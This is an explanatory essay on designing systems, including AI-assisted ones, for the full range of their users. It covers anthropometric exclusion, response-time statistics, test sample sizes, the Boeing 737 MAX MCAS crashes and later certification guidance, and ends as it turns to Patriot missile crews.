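# Designing AI-assisted systems for the range of people who will use them

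## How designers define who will use a system

Human factors is the field concerned with fitting equipment, software and jobs to the people who use them. When a system relies on a person to act, check a result or step in when something goes wrong, its designers have to work out who will use it and what they can reasonably expect those people to do. Engineers were asking these questions about aircraft and flying clothes by the middle of the twentieth century. The questions now apply to artificial intelligence too, because many AI products rely on a person as the safeguard. For example, a doctor may confirm what software marked on a scan, or a driver may take the wheel when the car cannot cope. Specialists call this human oversight, which means watching an automated system and correcting, overriding or stopping it.

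The user population is everyone who will actually use a system, with their full range of abilities. These people can be quite different from the ones the manufacturer had in mind. A user group is a part of that population whose tasks, knowledge or abilities differ from the rest in ways that matter for use, such as night-shift nurses or people who have never owned a smartphone. A lay user is someone without professional training in the task.

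### Capability and demand

Capability is a person's ability to see, hear, reach, understand, decide and react in the conditions of use. Demand is what a system requires of its user for a task to succeed. A warning in small grey type places a demand on eyesight. A person who reads it easily at a desk may miss it at night in a moving vehicle, which is why the definition of capability includes the conditions of use. When demand exceeds capability, the user fails at the task or completes it with delays and mistakes.

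In *Exploring a capability-demand interaction model for inclusive design evaluation*, linear relationships between people's measured capabilities and a product's demands generally explained little of how well they did the task, and several capabilities seemed to interact. For example, someone with weak sight and an excellent memory may cope with a menu that someone with average sight and memory can't use. The model is a decent guide to who is likely to struggle, but it predicts poorly how any one person will do, so it is worth finishing with a test on real people.

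Designers first list the user groups, measure how widely the relevant abilities vary, and decide how much the system will demand of its users. They then test the design with representative users, who resemble the real users in the ways that affect the task. Finally, they decide what to do about people who cannot meet the system's demands. They can redesign the system, train the users, select only those who can meet the demands, or provide a fallback, which is what the system does if the user does not respond as required.

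*Guidelines for Using Anthropometric Data in Product Design* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2004) says that listing the groups of people who will use a product is the easiest step, and that designers often skip it. It also points out that standard tables of body measurements may be almost useless for designing the home of someone who uses a wheelchair. Armed forces record the list of users in a document called a target audience description. Elsewhere, the list may be reduced to a slogan. The National Academies' *Defining Requirements and Design* gives "the system must be intuitive to use" as an example of a requirement too vague to help anyone. A usable requirement specifies the users, their tasks and their surroundings, target values for measures such as success rate and time taken, and, in advance, the test that will determine whether the system meets those targets.

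Measuring how much users vary takes more work, and the results can surprise people who build software. *Relating age, digital interface competence, and exclusion* (Goodman-Deane, Bradley and Clarkson, 2021) reports a survey of 338 adults in England and Wales. Interviewers showed them pictures of a phone screen on paper cards and asked what they would do first to reach a simple goal, such as returning to the previous screen. Among those aged 75 and over, 44% got none of the eight tasks right. Only about thirty participants were that old, so the true share could easily be fifteen percentage points higher or lower, and pointing at a card is not the same as using a phone. Even at the low end, many older patients could struggle to book at a clinic that takes bookings only through an app.

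More general skills also vary widely. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* covers people aged 16 to 65, mostly in rich countries. On average, 26% scored at the two lowest levels in literacy and 29% in adaptive problem solving, which means defining a problem, finding the information needed to solve it and carrying out the solution. In Chile, 44% of adults scored that low in all three skills, compared with 7% in Japan. Written instructions that work in one country may be too hard for a large minority in another. The survey also excludes people over 65, so it leaves out many of the people Goodman-Deane and her colleagues would worry about most.

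### The average airman

Once designers know how much people vary, they set what the design will demand of them, often by percentile. A percentile is the value below which a given share of a population falls on one measure. If the 95th percentile for height is 6 feet 1 inch, a doorway of that height lets 95% of people through without stooping. The method works well for a doorway because only one measure matters. Daniels (1952), who gives this example in *The "Average Man"?*, was mainly concerned with what happens when several measures matter.

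In 1950 the US Air Force measured more than 4,000 of its flying personnel, taking about 130 measurements of each man. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, used the results to criticize what he saw as engineers' habit of designing for the "average man". He picked ten measurements useful for making clothes and checked how many of 4,063 men were near the average on all ten. He defined "near" generously, as within about three-tenths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the mean. That range included roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men on any one measurement and, for most of the ten, covered at least a full clothing size.

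Daniels then took the measures one at a time and dropped every man who fell outside the range. The middle column of the table gives his count of the men who remained. The right-hand column, calculated from his figures for each measure separately, gives the number who would have remained if the ten measures had been independent of one another.

| Measure applied | Men remaining | Expected if measures were unrelated |
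|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated to some extent, which is why 73 men remained after four rounds when chance alone would have left 22. Still, no one passed every round. Daniels examined 100 other measurements of one of the two men who lasted nine rounds, and 38 of them fell outside the middle 40% of the population. He concluded that the average man is rare and "very hard to fit".

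Later retellings have added to the story. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) draws on a popular 2015 book to connect it with a run of accidents in badly fitting cockpits, with as many as seventeen crashes in one day. Daniels mentioned no crashes. The men he studied were flying personnel in general, not only pilots, and his ten measures came from tailoring, though he remarked that cockpit measures would have given much the same result.

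The finding has held up. Pettys-Baker and her colleagues repeated the exercise on newer data with a slightly wider band. Only 3 of 6,068 US military personnel fell within the band on all ten measures, and none of 2,391 civilians did. Perhaps one person in two thousand is near average on every measure, which is too few to sustain a manufacturer.

### Why limits set one at a time exclude so many

The obvious fix is to design for a range, commonly everyone between the 5th and the 95th percentile. This range excludes a tenth of the population on any one measure, but each added measure excludes more people, just as it did in Daniels's sample until no one remained. If the measures are unrelated, two of them together admit 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% of people. Ten admit 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a specification with ten measures excludes about two in three people.

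Correlated measures exclude fewer people. If all ten measures ranked people in exactly the same order, the same tenth would fail every time and 90% would still pass. Real body measurements are only partly correlated. Moroney and Smith (1972), in *Empirical Reduction in Potential User Population*, found that 5th-to-95th percentile limits on 13 cockpit measures excluded 52.6% of 1,547 naval aviators. Unrelated measures would have excluded about 75%, and perfectly correlated ones 10%.

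In the step-by-step count, sitting height came first and excluded 9.8% of the men. Seated eye height correlates with sitting height at 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement), so most of the men it would have excluded had already gone, and it excluded only another 3.7%. Forward reach correlates with sitting height at just 0.38, and it excluded another 7.1%. Many of the excluded men were not unusual overall, as 355 of the 814 failed on only one measure.

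Correlation between skills can increase exclusion. If the quickest people on a task tend to be careless, a system that demands both speed and care will exclude more people than multiplying the two pass rates predicts, because people who are fast enough are more likely to lack the necessary care.

Designing for a wider range of each body measurement may still exclude many people. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society describes a mock-up of the T-1 aircraft's cockpit, designed for the "1st and 99th percentile" pilot. Trials showed that nine in ten of the women pilots, eight in ten of the black men and three in ten of the white men could not have flown the aircraft. A pilot with a low seated eye height had to raise the seat to see over the nose. If the same pilot had long legs or large thighs, the raised seat pushed them against the control yoke, which then would not turn. The problem was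 the combination of measurements, none of them extreme, so the society advises designers to work from cases, each a realistic set of measurements that the design must fit all at once. Similarly, an app may pass separate checks for people with poor sight and for people with no experience of touchscreens, yet not suit someone who has both problems.

### Ten seconds to respond

For a person whose job is to step in, response time often matters more than body size. A hypothetical system sounds an alarm and gives its user 10 seconds to respond. The median response time is 5 seconds. The times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the times themselves have a long tail of slow responses.

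On the logarithmic scale, the limit lies (ln 10 − ln 5) / 0.5 = 1.39 standard deviations above the median. About 8% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about one response in twelve comes too late, even though the average user responds with seconds to spare.

A designer who knows only the typical response time knows very little about how often the alarm will fail, because the spread matters as much as the median here. With a median of 5 seconds, 1% of responses would be late if the standard deviation of the logarithms of the response times were 0.3, and 16% would be late if it were 0.7.

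The rate of late responses also depends on who the users are. Suppose a fifth of them belong to a slower group, with a median response time of 8 seconds and the same relative spread. About a third of that group's responses miss the limit, which raises the overall rate to 13%, and the group accounts for half of all late responses. A test that recruited nobody from the group would miss that half, which is the easiest to find.

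The original 8% is also ambiguous. It might mean that 8% of people are always too slow, or that everybody is too slow 8% of the time, when they are tired or looking elsewhere. A selection test can screen out people who are always too slow, but it cannot stop people from being slow occasionally. With only one trial per participant, the designer cannot tell which of the two applies.

### What a small test can find

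If a problem affects a share p of users, one participant drawn at random has a chance of 1 − p of not meeting it, and the chance that n participants all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that the test reveals the problem at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a problem affects 10% of users, a test with five participants has a 41% chance of revealing it, and a test with fifteen has a 79% chance. A 95% chance requires 29 participants, or 299 if the problem affects 1% of users.

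Small tests are good at catching problems that affect a large share of users. Five participants have a 97% chance of exposing a problem that affects half of all users. This is consistent with the National Academies' advice that testing with three to five people can give warning of major problems, such as a task that none of them can finish. Small tests are also cheap enough to repeat after each design change.

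Even when all fifteen participants in a test succeed, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a problem that affects up to 18% of users. In the alarm example, there is a 27% chance that fifteen participants would each beat the 10-second limit on a single trial, leaving the designer satisfied. A small test can therefore show that a serious problem exists, but it can't rule out a rare one, which is what the designer most needs to do when a rare failure could kill somebody.

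The formula also overstates a test's chance of finding a problem, because it assumes that participants are a fair sample of the user population, that anyone prone to the problem will run into it during the session, and that an observer will notice. Testing only colleagues violates the first assumption. If a problem affects only first-time users, p is zero among the staff who built the product, and testing any number of them will not reveal it. Similarly, a total of fifteen participants doesn't mean much if only three come from the group most at risk, because only those three test the product for that group. Regulators of airliners and defibrillators have therefore written rules about who belongs in the sample.

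### The people whom the demand leaves out

A late response to the alarm is a use error, which is an action or failure to act that leads to a result other than the one the maker intended or the user expected. Calling it a use error does not blame the 8%, who may not have been careless. A designer who knew the distribution could have predicted how many there would be.

Redesign is usually the first remedy to consider. Allowing 16 seconds instead of 10 would cut late responses to about 1%, but it often means sounding the alarm earlier, on weaker evidence, which causes more false alarms. Training could also reach 1% by lowering the median response time to about 3 seconds, provided that users attend it and remember what they learn. Another form of redesign automates the task entirely. In *Integrating Human Performance Models into Early Design Stages to Support Accessibility*, Knisely (2021) developed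 a way to make that choice early, using devices for managing one's own diabetes as the example. He grouped people by ability using national survey data and asked physicians to estimate how well each group would perform each kind of task. A program then divided the functions between user and machine, balancing the number of people served against the complexity of the product. Sixteen engineering students divided the functions less efficiently by hand, although they named user capability and cost as their priorities. Because the performance figures were physicians' estimates, this is evidence that the trade-off is hard to work out mentally, but not yet that the program's devices would work better in patients' homes.

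When a machine takes over a function, the person usually has to check its work. People doing this are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A person's unaided skill is therefore a poor estimate of their skill as a checker. Someone who would spot a fault on an unmarked form may miss it on a form that the software has already marked as correct. A test of human oversight has to include cases in which the machine is wrong, and testers have to plant them because few would turn up by chance. If the software errs once in 100 cases, a participant who reviews 20 has only an 18% chance of seeing an error.

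Selection fits the people to the machine. It can be reasonable, but it can also hide a bad design, because people who would have struggled never reach the controls. The U.S. Air Force's *New Acquisition Guidance Leverages Diverse Talent Pool for Competitive Edge* (2020) describes an example. The minimum body sizes for flight training were still based on a 1967 survey of male pilots, and they excluded 44% of American women unless they obtained a waiver. The F-15 fighter accommodated 8.9% of women. For fifty years pilots had fitted their cockpits tolerably well, partly because the rules excluded people who did not. In August 2020 the service told its programme managers to design new crew stations and flight equipment for the central 95% of the men and women in its recruiting population. As an interim measure, it gave them eight body-size cases to work from.

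Some users will still fail some of the time, so designers also need to consider error tolerance, which is how far a system limits the harm when its user makes a mistake or responds late. In the invented alarm example, if the machine stops by itself in a safe state after ten seconds, the 8% of responses that are late result only in lost time. If it carries on, the same late responses may lead to deaths. This automatic fallback is the only remedy that does not depend on the user's capability, but it is not always available. A factory press can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a patient whose heart has stopped cannot safely wait.

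How much a designer can rely on selection and training depends on who controls access to the system. Airlines choose their pilots, train them and retest them periodically. Missile crews and radiologists also go through selection and long training. Employers choose their office workers and programmers, but seldom for their skill at checking an AI's output. Drivers need a licence. Members of the public need only a phone to ask a chatbot about their symptoms, and the bystander who opens a defibrillator case could be anyone. The cases are ordered from the most selected users to the least.

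## Airline pilots and the Boeing 737 MAX

Because airlines select, train and retest their pilots, manufacturers can expect more of them than of almost any other users, and airliner safety assessments have long relied on the crew to handle certain failures. That reliance went badly wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blamed flawed design, commercial pressure, faulty assumptions about how fast pilots would respond, and weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

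### How one faulty sensor moved the tail

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing found in testing that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In response, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

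*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the original version of MCAS worked. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. When the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer towards nose-down, and it moved the stabilizer back when the reading dropped again. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS started again.

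With a working sensor, the reading falls as the nose comes down, so MCAS stops by itself. If the sensor is stuck at a false high reading, MCAS keeps pushing the nose down however often the pilot corrects it. To stop it for good, the pilots had to flip two cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor, and then trim with a hand-turned wheel.

The same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, which triggered messages that the left and right displays disagreed. This could begin at takeoff, while the flaps were still out and MCAS was inactive. By the time the nose started to drop, the crew was already dealing with a stall warning and conflicting instruments. They also had no reason to suspect MCAS, because neither the flight manual nor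 their training mentioned it, according to a statement by the head of Indonesia's investigation in PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before the FAA certifies an airliner, the manufacturer lists what could go wrong and rates each hazard as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. One hazard on Boeing's list was MCAS moving the stabilizer as far as it could when it should not have moved it at all. Boeing told the NTSB that, following FAA guidance, it had made four assumptions about how pilots would handle this, and that it made the same ones for all its models:

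- Pilots readily recognize an unintended input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures that they have memorized in training.

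Boeing concluded that a pilot would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier, and could hold the aircraft level with the column alone. If the movement continued, the pilot would recognize a "runaway stabilizer" and use the cutout switches. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", meaning it would be rare and might reduce the crew's control or add to their workload.

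Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond therefore determined how reliable the system had to be. If Boeing had allowed for crews that did not respond in time, it would have had to count a crash as a possible result of the same malfunction, which would have called for a more severe rating and stricter safeguards. The rating it used allowed a function that one bad sensor could trigger.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS activation within a few seconds. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had used FAA guidance of three seconds. CBS News, reporting on congressional investigators' findings, gave the figure as about four. But in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator,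 and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing staff recorded this in six internal reports over several years, but the company never told the FAA, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. One slow trial is weak evidence of how pilots in general would respond, but it gave Boeing a good reason to run more trials.

Boeing tested how pilots responded to unintended MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer at the speed and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose go down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor, and the pilots had no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude warnings. The Indonesian investigators added that Boeing had not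 looked at repeated activations. The tests could show whether a pilot can handle a moving stabilizer in an otherwise quiet cockpit, but not whether a pilot can do so while working out which of several alarms matters most, as the real situation required.

Accounts differ on how far Boeing revisited the rating after it extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, but nobody added the missing alarms. The NTSB recorded that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator and the rating stayed the same. According to Aviation Week, congressional investigators faulted Boeing for not re-running its safety assessments on the new logic.

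### What the three crews did

Three crews faced the fault in passenger service, and the first landed safely. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft's left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the pilots trimmed it back up. This happened several times before they noticed the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the switches to cutout, set them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and cut the motor out again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. Afterwards the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light.

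The next crew flew the aircraft with the same fault. They too countered the first nose-down movement with the trim switches, and did so again when it returned five seconds later. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, but only partly in the last few cases, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. The NTSB's account of the flight does not mention any use of the cutout switches.

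Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and instructed pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, later revealed that the FAA had concluded 99 crews in 100 could follow the directive and react within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The agency had also projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's life if nobody fixed the problem. At one failure per hundred crews, 15 accidents would correspond to about 1,500 false activations, so even a 99% success rate is poor protection against a fault that recurs across a large fleet for decades.

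The Ethiopian crew flew after the directive. Their left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly trimmed it back. He fully countered the second push, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them, as the directive required. That stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer where it was, so they had to keep pulling on the column. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, put the captain's pull at 100 to 125 pounds after the first activation and 80 pounds when the crew used the switches. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had turned electric trim back on, possibly because the hand wheel had become too hard to turn. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down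 again.

Boeing had assumed a single event followed by a single response, but each of these crews had to recognize a pattern while responding to other alarms. Even the crew that landed took several activations to recognize the problem. The crew of flight 610 repeatedly re-trimmed, as Boeing had expected, but that only delayed the next activation. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches, but too late to restore normal control forces.

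Relying on memorized procedures was optimistic too, and there was earlier evidence of that. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes a 2005 study in which Au asked 16 airline pilots of the 737 to recall memory items for various malfunctions without a chance to revise. The pilots sat in front of a poster of the flight deck, under no pressure, yet they had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the right procedure, and they made mistakes in recalling the steps. Au found that airline pilots studied these items only before a proficiency check, usually every six or twelve months. One airline's runaway stabilizer checklist for the previous 737 generation had ten memory items, while the FAA has since advised a maximum of three.

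### The NTSB's findings

In a report published in September 2019, while the accident investigations were still under way, the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' responses had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. Competing alarms add to workload, narrow attention and make it harder to choose a procedure. The crews had nothing to help them identify the most effective action. The NTSB compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a succession of failure messages did not help the pilots trace what they saw to blocked airspeed probes.

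It made seven recommendations to the FAA. One was to have Boeing redo the MAX assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots, this time considering every alert that might accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. The FAA should also have the manufacturers of all other US airliners do the same, and alert foreign regulators. The other four asked the FAA to develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, write those methods into its rules, set standards for displays that direct a crew to the most urgent action, and then require such displays on airliners.

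The FAA had known about the gap in methods since at least 2002, when a joint study by the agency and the industry found no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design and judged the existing qualitative methods unsatisfactory. The guidance under which Boeing certified the MAX dated from 1988. The FAA told manufacturers they could assume crews would respond appropriately, provided their designs minimized crew errors, but gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

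### How much of the blame belongs to the crews

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report on flight 302 in December 2022. The BEA, which had taken part in the investigation, objected that they listed only MCAS as a probable cause. In its view, the crew's actions and poor coordination also contributed, especially before MCAS first activated.

When the stick shaker started, the pilots should have disconnected the autopilot and the automatic throttle and gently lowered the nose, but they only lowered the nose. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot, and on the third try it stayed on for 33 seconds. Nobody began the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft exceeded its 340-knot limit by at least 20 knots. According to the BEA, the excess speed and insufficient trimming made the forces on the column and the hand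 wheel unmanageable. The captain asked "What's going on?" and got no reply. The first officer had 300 total flying hours and seemed overwhelmed from the start.

The BEA also blamed Ethiopian Airlines' training. After the Lion Air crash, the airline distributed the information about MCAS only through an electronic system called Logipad, which gave it no way to check that pilots had read and understood the information. This was a weak substitute for practice with a fault that crews had to diagnose within seconds.

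The NTSB similarly criticized the Ethiopian investigators for paying too little attention to human performance, and later repeated its concerns about several of their report's findings (NTSB, 2023). According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance mattered even more than the design and certification mistakes that created the conditions for the accident.

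Some wider evidence supports the view that experience matters. Chandra and her colleagues reviewed the reports on five accidents, including both MAX crashes, and found that experienced crews made well-reasoned and well-timed decisions and that time pressure can worsen a crew's response. The FAA had chosen the five accidents, and the researchers call their observations somewhat speculative.

The BEA makes a convincing case that better flying might have saved flight 302, but its argument is less convincing as a defence of Boeing's assumptions. A 300-hour first officer and a captain under severe stress were among the aircraft's users, whether or not Boeing had anticipated them. The BEA thinks the crew probably never saw the airspeed and altitude messages, since nobody mentioned them on the voice recording. Boeing's simulator tests left out effects of this kind, such as a pilot missing a message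 while the control column is shaking.

The NTSB's principle is that designers should limit the consequences of any human error, including a wrong response to a malfunction. No design can tolerate every error, and a crew that leaves takeoff thrust on will eventually be in trouble in any airliner. But some error tolerance would have been easy to add to the 737 MAX. On all three flights, the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees or more, so a simple comparison would have revealed the fault before MCAS moved the stabilizer. By the time of the NTSB's report, Boeing had developed a software update with additional layers of protection and was revising its procedures and training.

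### How quickly pilots respond

The FAA later commissioned a search for better figures. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) reviewed the literature for the Volpe Center, the US Department of Transportation's research centre. They found surprisingly little data, and noted that manufacturers collect response times but rarely publish them. The most relevant figures come from simulator studies of a single aircraft in the early 1980s. When an alert required immediate action, pilots took two to three seconds to notice it, five to six to decide what to do, and one to two to begin doing it, for a total of 8 to 11 seconds.

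Other figures in the review vary with how well prepared the pilot was.

| Situation | Response time |
|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance instruction, in an early simulator study | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same kind of instruction after 40 seconds' warning | Under 2 seconds |
| General alert requiring immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds |
| Unexpected behaviour by the autopilot | 18 seconds on average, among the 7 of 16 pilots who resolved it |
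| Bird strike that disabled both engines over New York in 2009 | 35 seconds, the NTSB's allowance for recognizing the damage and choosing a course |

The autopilot study is the closest of these to the MAX accidents. Its participants came from a French aerospace engineering school and had between 15 and 700 hours' experience with automated functions. In the simulator, air traffic control told them to speed up and descend, but the automation levelled the aircraft off to stop it going too fast. This baffled nine of the 16, while the other seven worked out what was happening and reduced speed. When the researchers added a cue that showed the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, every pilot responded correctly. With so few participants, the true success rate without the cue could plausibly be from 20% to 70%, and these were not airline crews. Still, the 18-second average leaves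 out everyone who never solved the problem, so a designer who used it as a typical response time would be ignoring more than half the group.

Given these figures, the assumption that a pilot will respond within three or four seconds looks hard to defend, unless the pilot knows what is coming and has one practised action to perform. Pilots in the 1980s studies would still have been deciding what to do after four seconds. A pilot who took 8 to 11 seconds to respond to MCAS would have acted around the end of the first nose-down movement, and the next would have been due five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming.

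Cardosi and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from any such number. Results from one group of pilots may not apply to others, and performance changes with training, fatigue, workload and an airline's culture. They consider simulator results a "best case" because many other things can affect a real flight. The BEA reported that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to trim as much as necessary against MCAS. By this reasoning, their experience is weak evidence of what a surprised crew would do. Researchers who study drivers' reactions have also warned against using a single universal figure.

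Cardosi and colleagues think that professional test pilots are not the best predictors of what an airline crew will do, because experts diagnose problems differently from novices. If a Boeing test pilot in a simulator needed more than ten seconds to respond, it was risky to assume that airline pilots would need only four.

The reviewers go further and call it misguided to assign error rates to crews the way engineers assign failure rates to components, because people vary too much and a number from one test can be trusted more than it should be. That is a fair warning about precision, but assuming a correct response without giving a rate in effect sets the failure rate at zero, which is worse than a rough estimate. A manufacturer could instead assume that one crew in a hundred, or one in ten, responds late, and check whether the aircraft survives.

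### Choosing pilots for the test

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which turned some of these lessons into law. Section 119 requires the FAA to check that manufacturers have made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. Section 128 requires tests to include airline pilots with varying experience and pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA then issued a notice on using airline pilots in evaluations run by its Flight Standardization Boards, which recommend the minimum training for each aircraft type. The notice defines test subjects as FAA pilots "and/or" airline pilots, which leaves the boards considerable discretion.

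Much of the detailed method has come from manufacturers. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) set up a group of human-factors specialists to review the recommendations made after the crashes. GAMA (2023) grouped the work under topics that included crew assumptions, response time and representative pilots. In December 2024 it published a method for predicting crew errors and judging their severity, listed on the page of GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) followed a year later. Regulators already required representative pilots, but the working group found no other detailed guidance, from regulators or industry, on how to choose them. The group's guidance is voluntary and appeared more than seven years after the Lion Air crash, and the group was chaired by a Boeing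 specialist.

GAMA recommends three to five flight crews for a certification test, in line with European guidance, and more than three if the design is especially new or complex. The total includes any crew from the certifying authority, so a test with three crews might have only two from airlines. If the test concerns one pilot's tasks, the manufacturer may use three to five pilots, each paired in turn with a colleague who knows the script.

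The sample should include pilots near the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and, where practical, others with more than 3,000 hours. It should mix captains and first officers, but both members of a crew should come from the same airline so that differences in company procedures don't affect the result. The pilots should come from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds where practical. Height matters only if the test concerns reach or clearance, and GAMA suggests that such tests include pilots near 5 feet 2 inches and 6 feet 3 inches. GAMA prefers airline pilots and ranks development test pilots last. A test pilot who helped develop the design or prepare the test should not take part, because the test would not surprise them.

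GAMA also wants participants trained well enough beforehand that testers can rule out lack of training as the cause of any difficulty. This helps isolate design faults, but the test then shows little about pilots who learned of a new function from an electronic bulletin, so the manufacturer has to check separately that airlines will provide that level of training.

By the detection formula, a test with three crews has an 88% chance of revealing a problem that affects half of all crews, but only a 27% chance of revealing one that affects one crew in ten. A test with five crews does somewhat better, but it would still have only about a 5% chance of revealing a problem that affects one crew in a hundred, the failure rate the FAA accepted after the Lion Air crash. If all five crews succeed, a problem could still affect up to 45% of crews, at 95% confidence.

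None of the three MAX crews who met the fault in service responded as Boeing had assumed, so the problem was probably common, and a test with even three crews would have had a good chance of exposing it. The test would have needed a realistic scenario, with the stick shaker going, the instruments disagreeing and MCAS activating repeatedly. Without those conditions, Boeing could have tested hundreds of pilots and still missed the problem.

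GAMA's categories are sensible, but five crews cannot cover every combination of experience, language and role. If a problem affects half of low-time crews, a test with one such crew has a 50% chance of missing it.

Cardosi and colleagues see a drawback in recruiting more varied pilots. They and the FAA staff they interviewed welcomed airline pilots who were among the intended users, but several of the staff objected to including pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA doesn't control those pilots' training, so a board may not know what to conclude if one fails. In some cultures, pilots may be reluctant to admit difficulty. Pilots working in a second language have taken longer to respond to malfunctions when using English handbooks. Testers also need more pilots to see a reliable pattern when the pilots are more varied.

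The objection is strongest for the boards, which typically use two or three crews besides FAA pilots and set training requirements for American operators. It is much weaker for testing the design of an aircraft sold worldwide, and both MAX accidents involved foreign airlines. Suppose 40% of crews who read a confusing checklist in a second language cannot follow it, but all other crews can. Testing five crews of native English speakers would never reveal the problem. If two of the five worked in a second language, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 64%. The testers might not know at first whether to blame the wording, the training or the individual pilots, but they could run further trials to find out before the aircraft entered service.

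## Missile crews and the Patriot air defence system

Armies select and train their missile crews, as airlines do their pilots, but soldiers seldom stay in one job as long as pilots do. Designers of military equipment therefore have to plan for operators who are often fairly new to the job. The US armed forces describe these operators in a document called a target audience description.

### The target audience description

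A target audience description sets out who will operate and maintain a system. It records their aptitude, knowledge, experience and training, as well as their size, strength, sight and hearing. For a radar console, it might describe soldiers of average aptitude on their first posting, with normal colour vision and a few months of training.

US guidance places the description of users at the start of a programme. The Defense Acquisition University's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)* discusses it alongside the analysis of alternatives, when officials are still comparing solutions. Human-factors and personnel specialists usually draft the description. The programme manager is responsible for the human side of the whole system, and the systems engineer turns the users' abilities into measurable requirements. The description sets "boundary conditions" for the performance that a design may require.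 If a task demands more than the soldiers described can do, there is still time at this stage to change the task, the training or the choice of people.

The Department of Defense's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) divides these choices among seven areas, including the number and kind of people, their training and the design of the equipment. Instruction 5000.95, which the guidebook quotes, requires managers to plan for the users from the first requirements until the system's disposal, and to analyse the trade-offs among the areas. For example, a cheap console may be expensive over thirty years if it adds a month of training for every operator.

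The description is useful only while it remains true. An army can change its crews, their training or how they use the equipment long after the designers have finished, and the US Army changed all three for Patriot.

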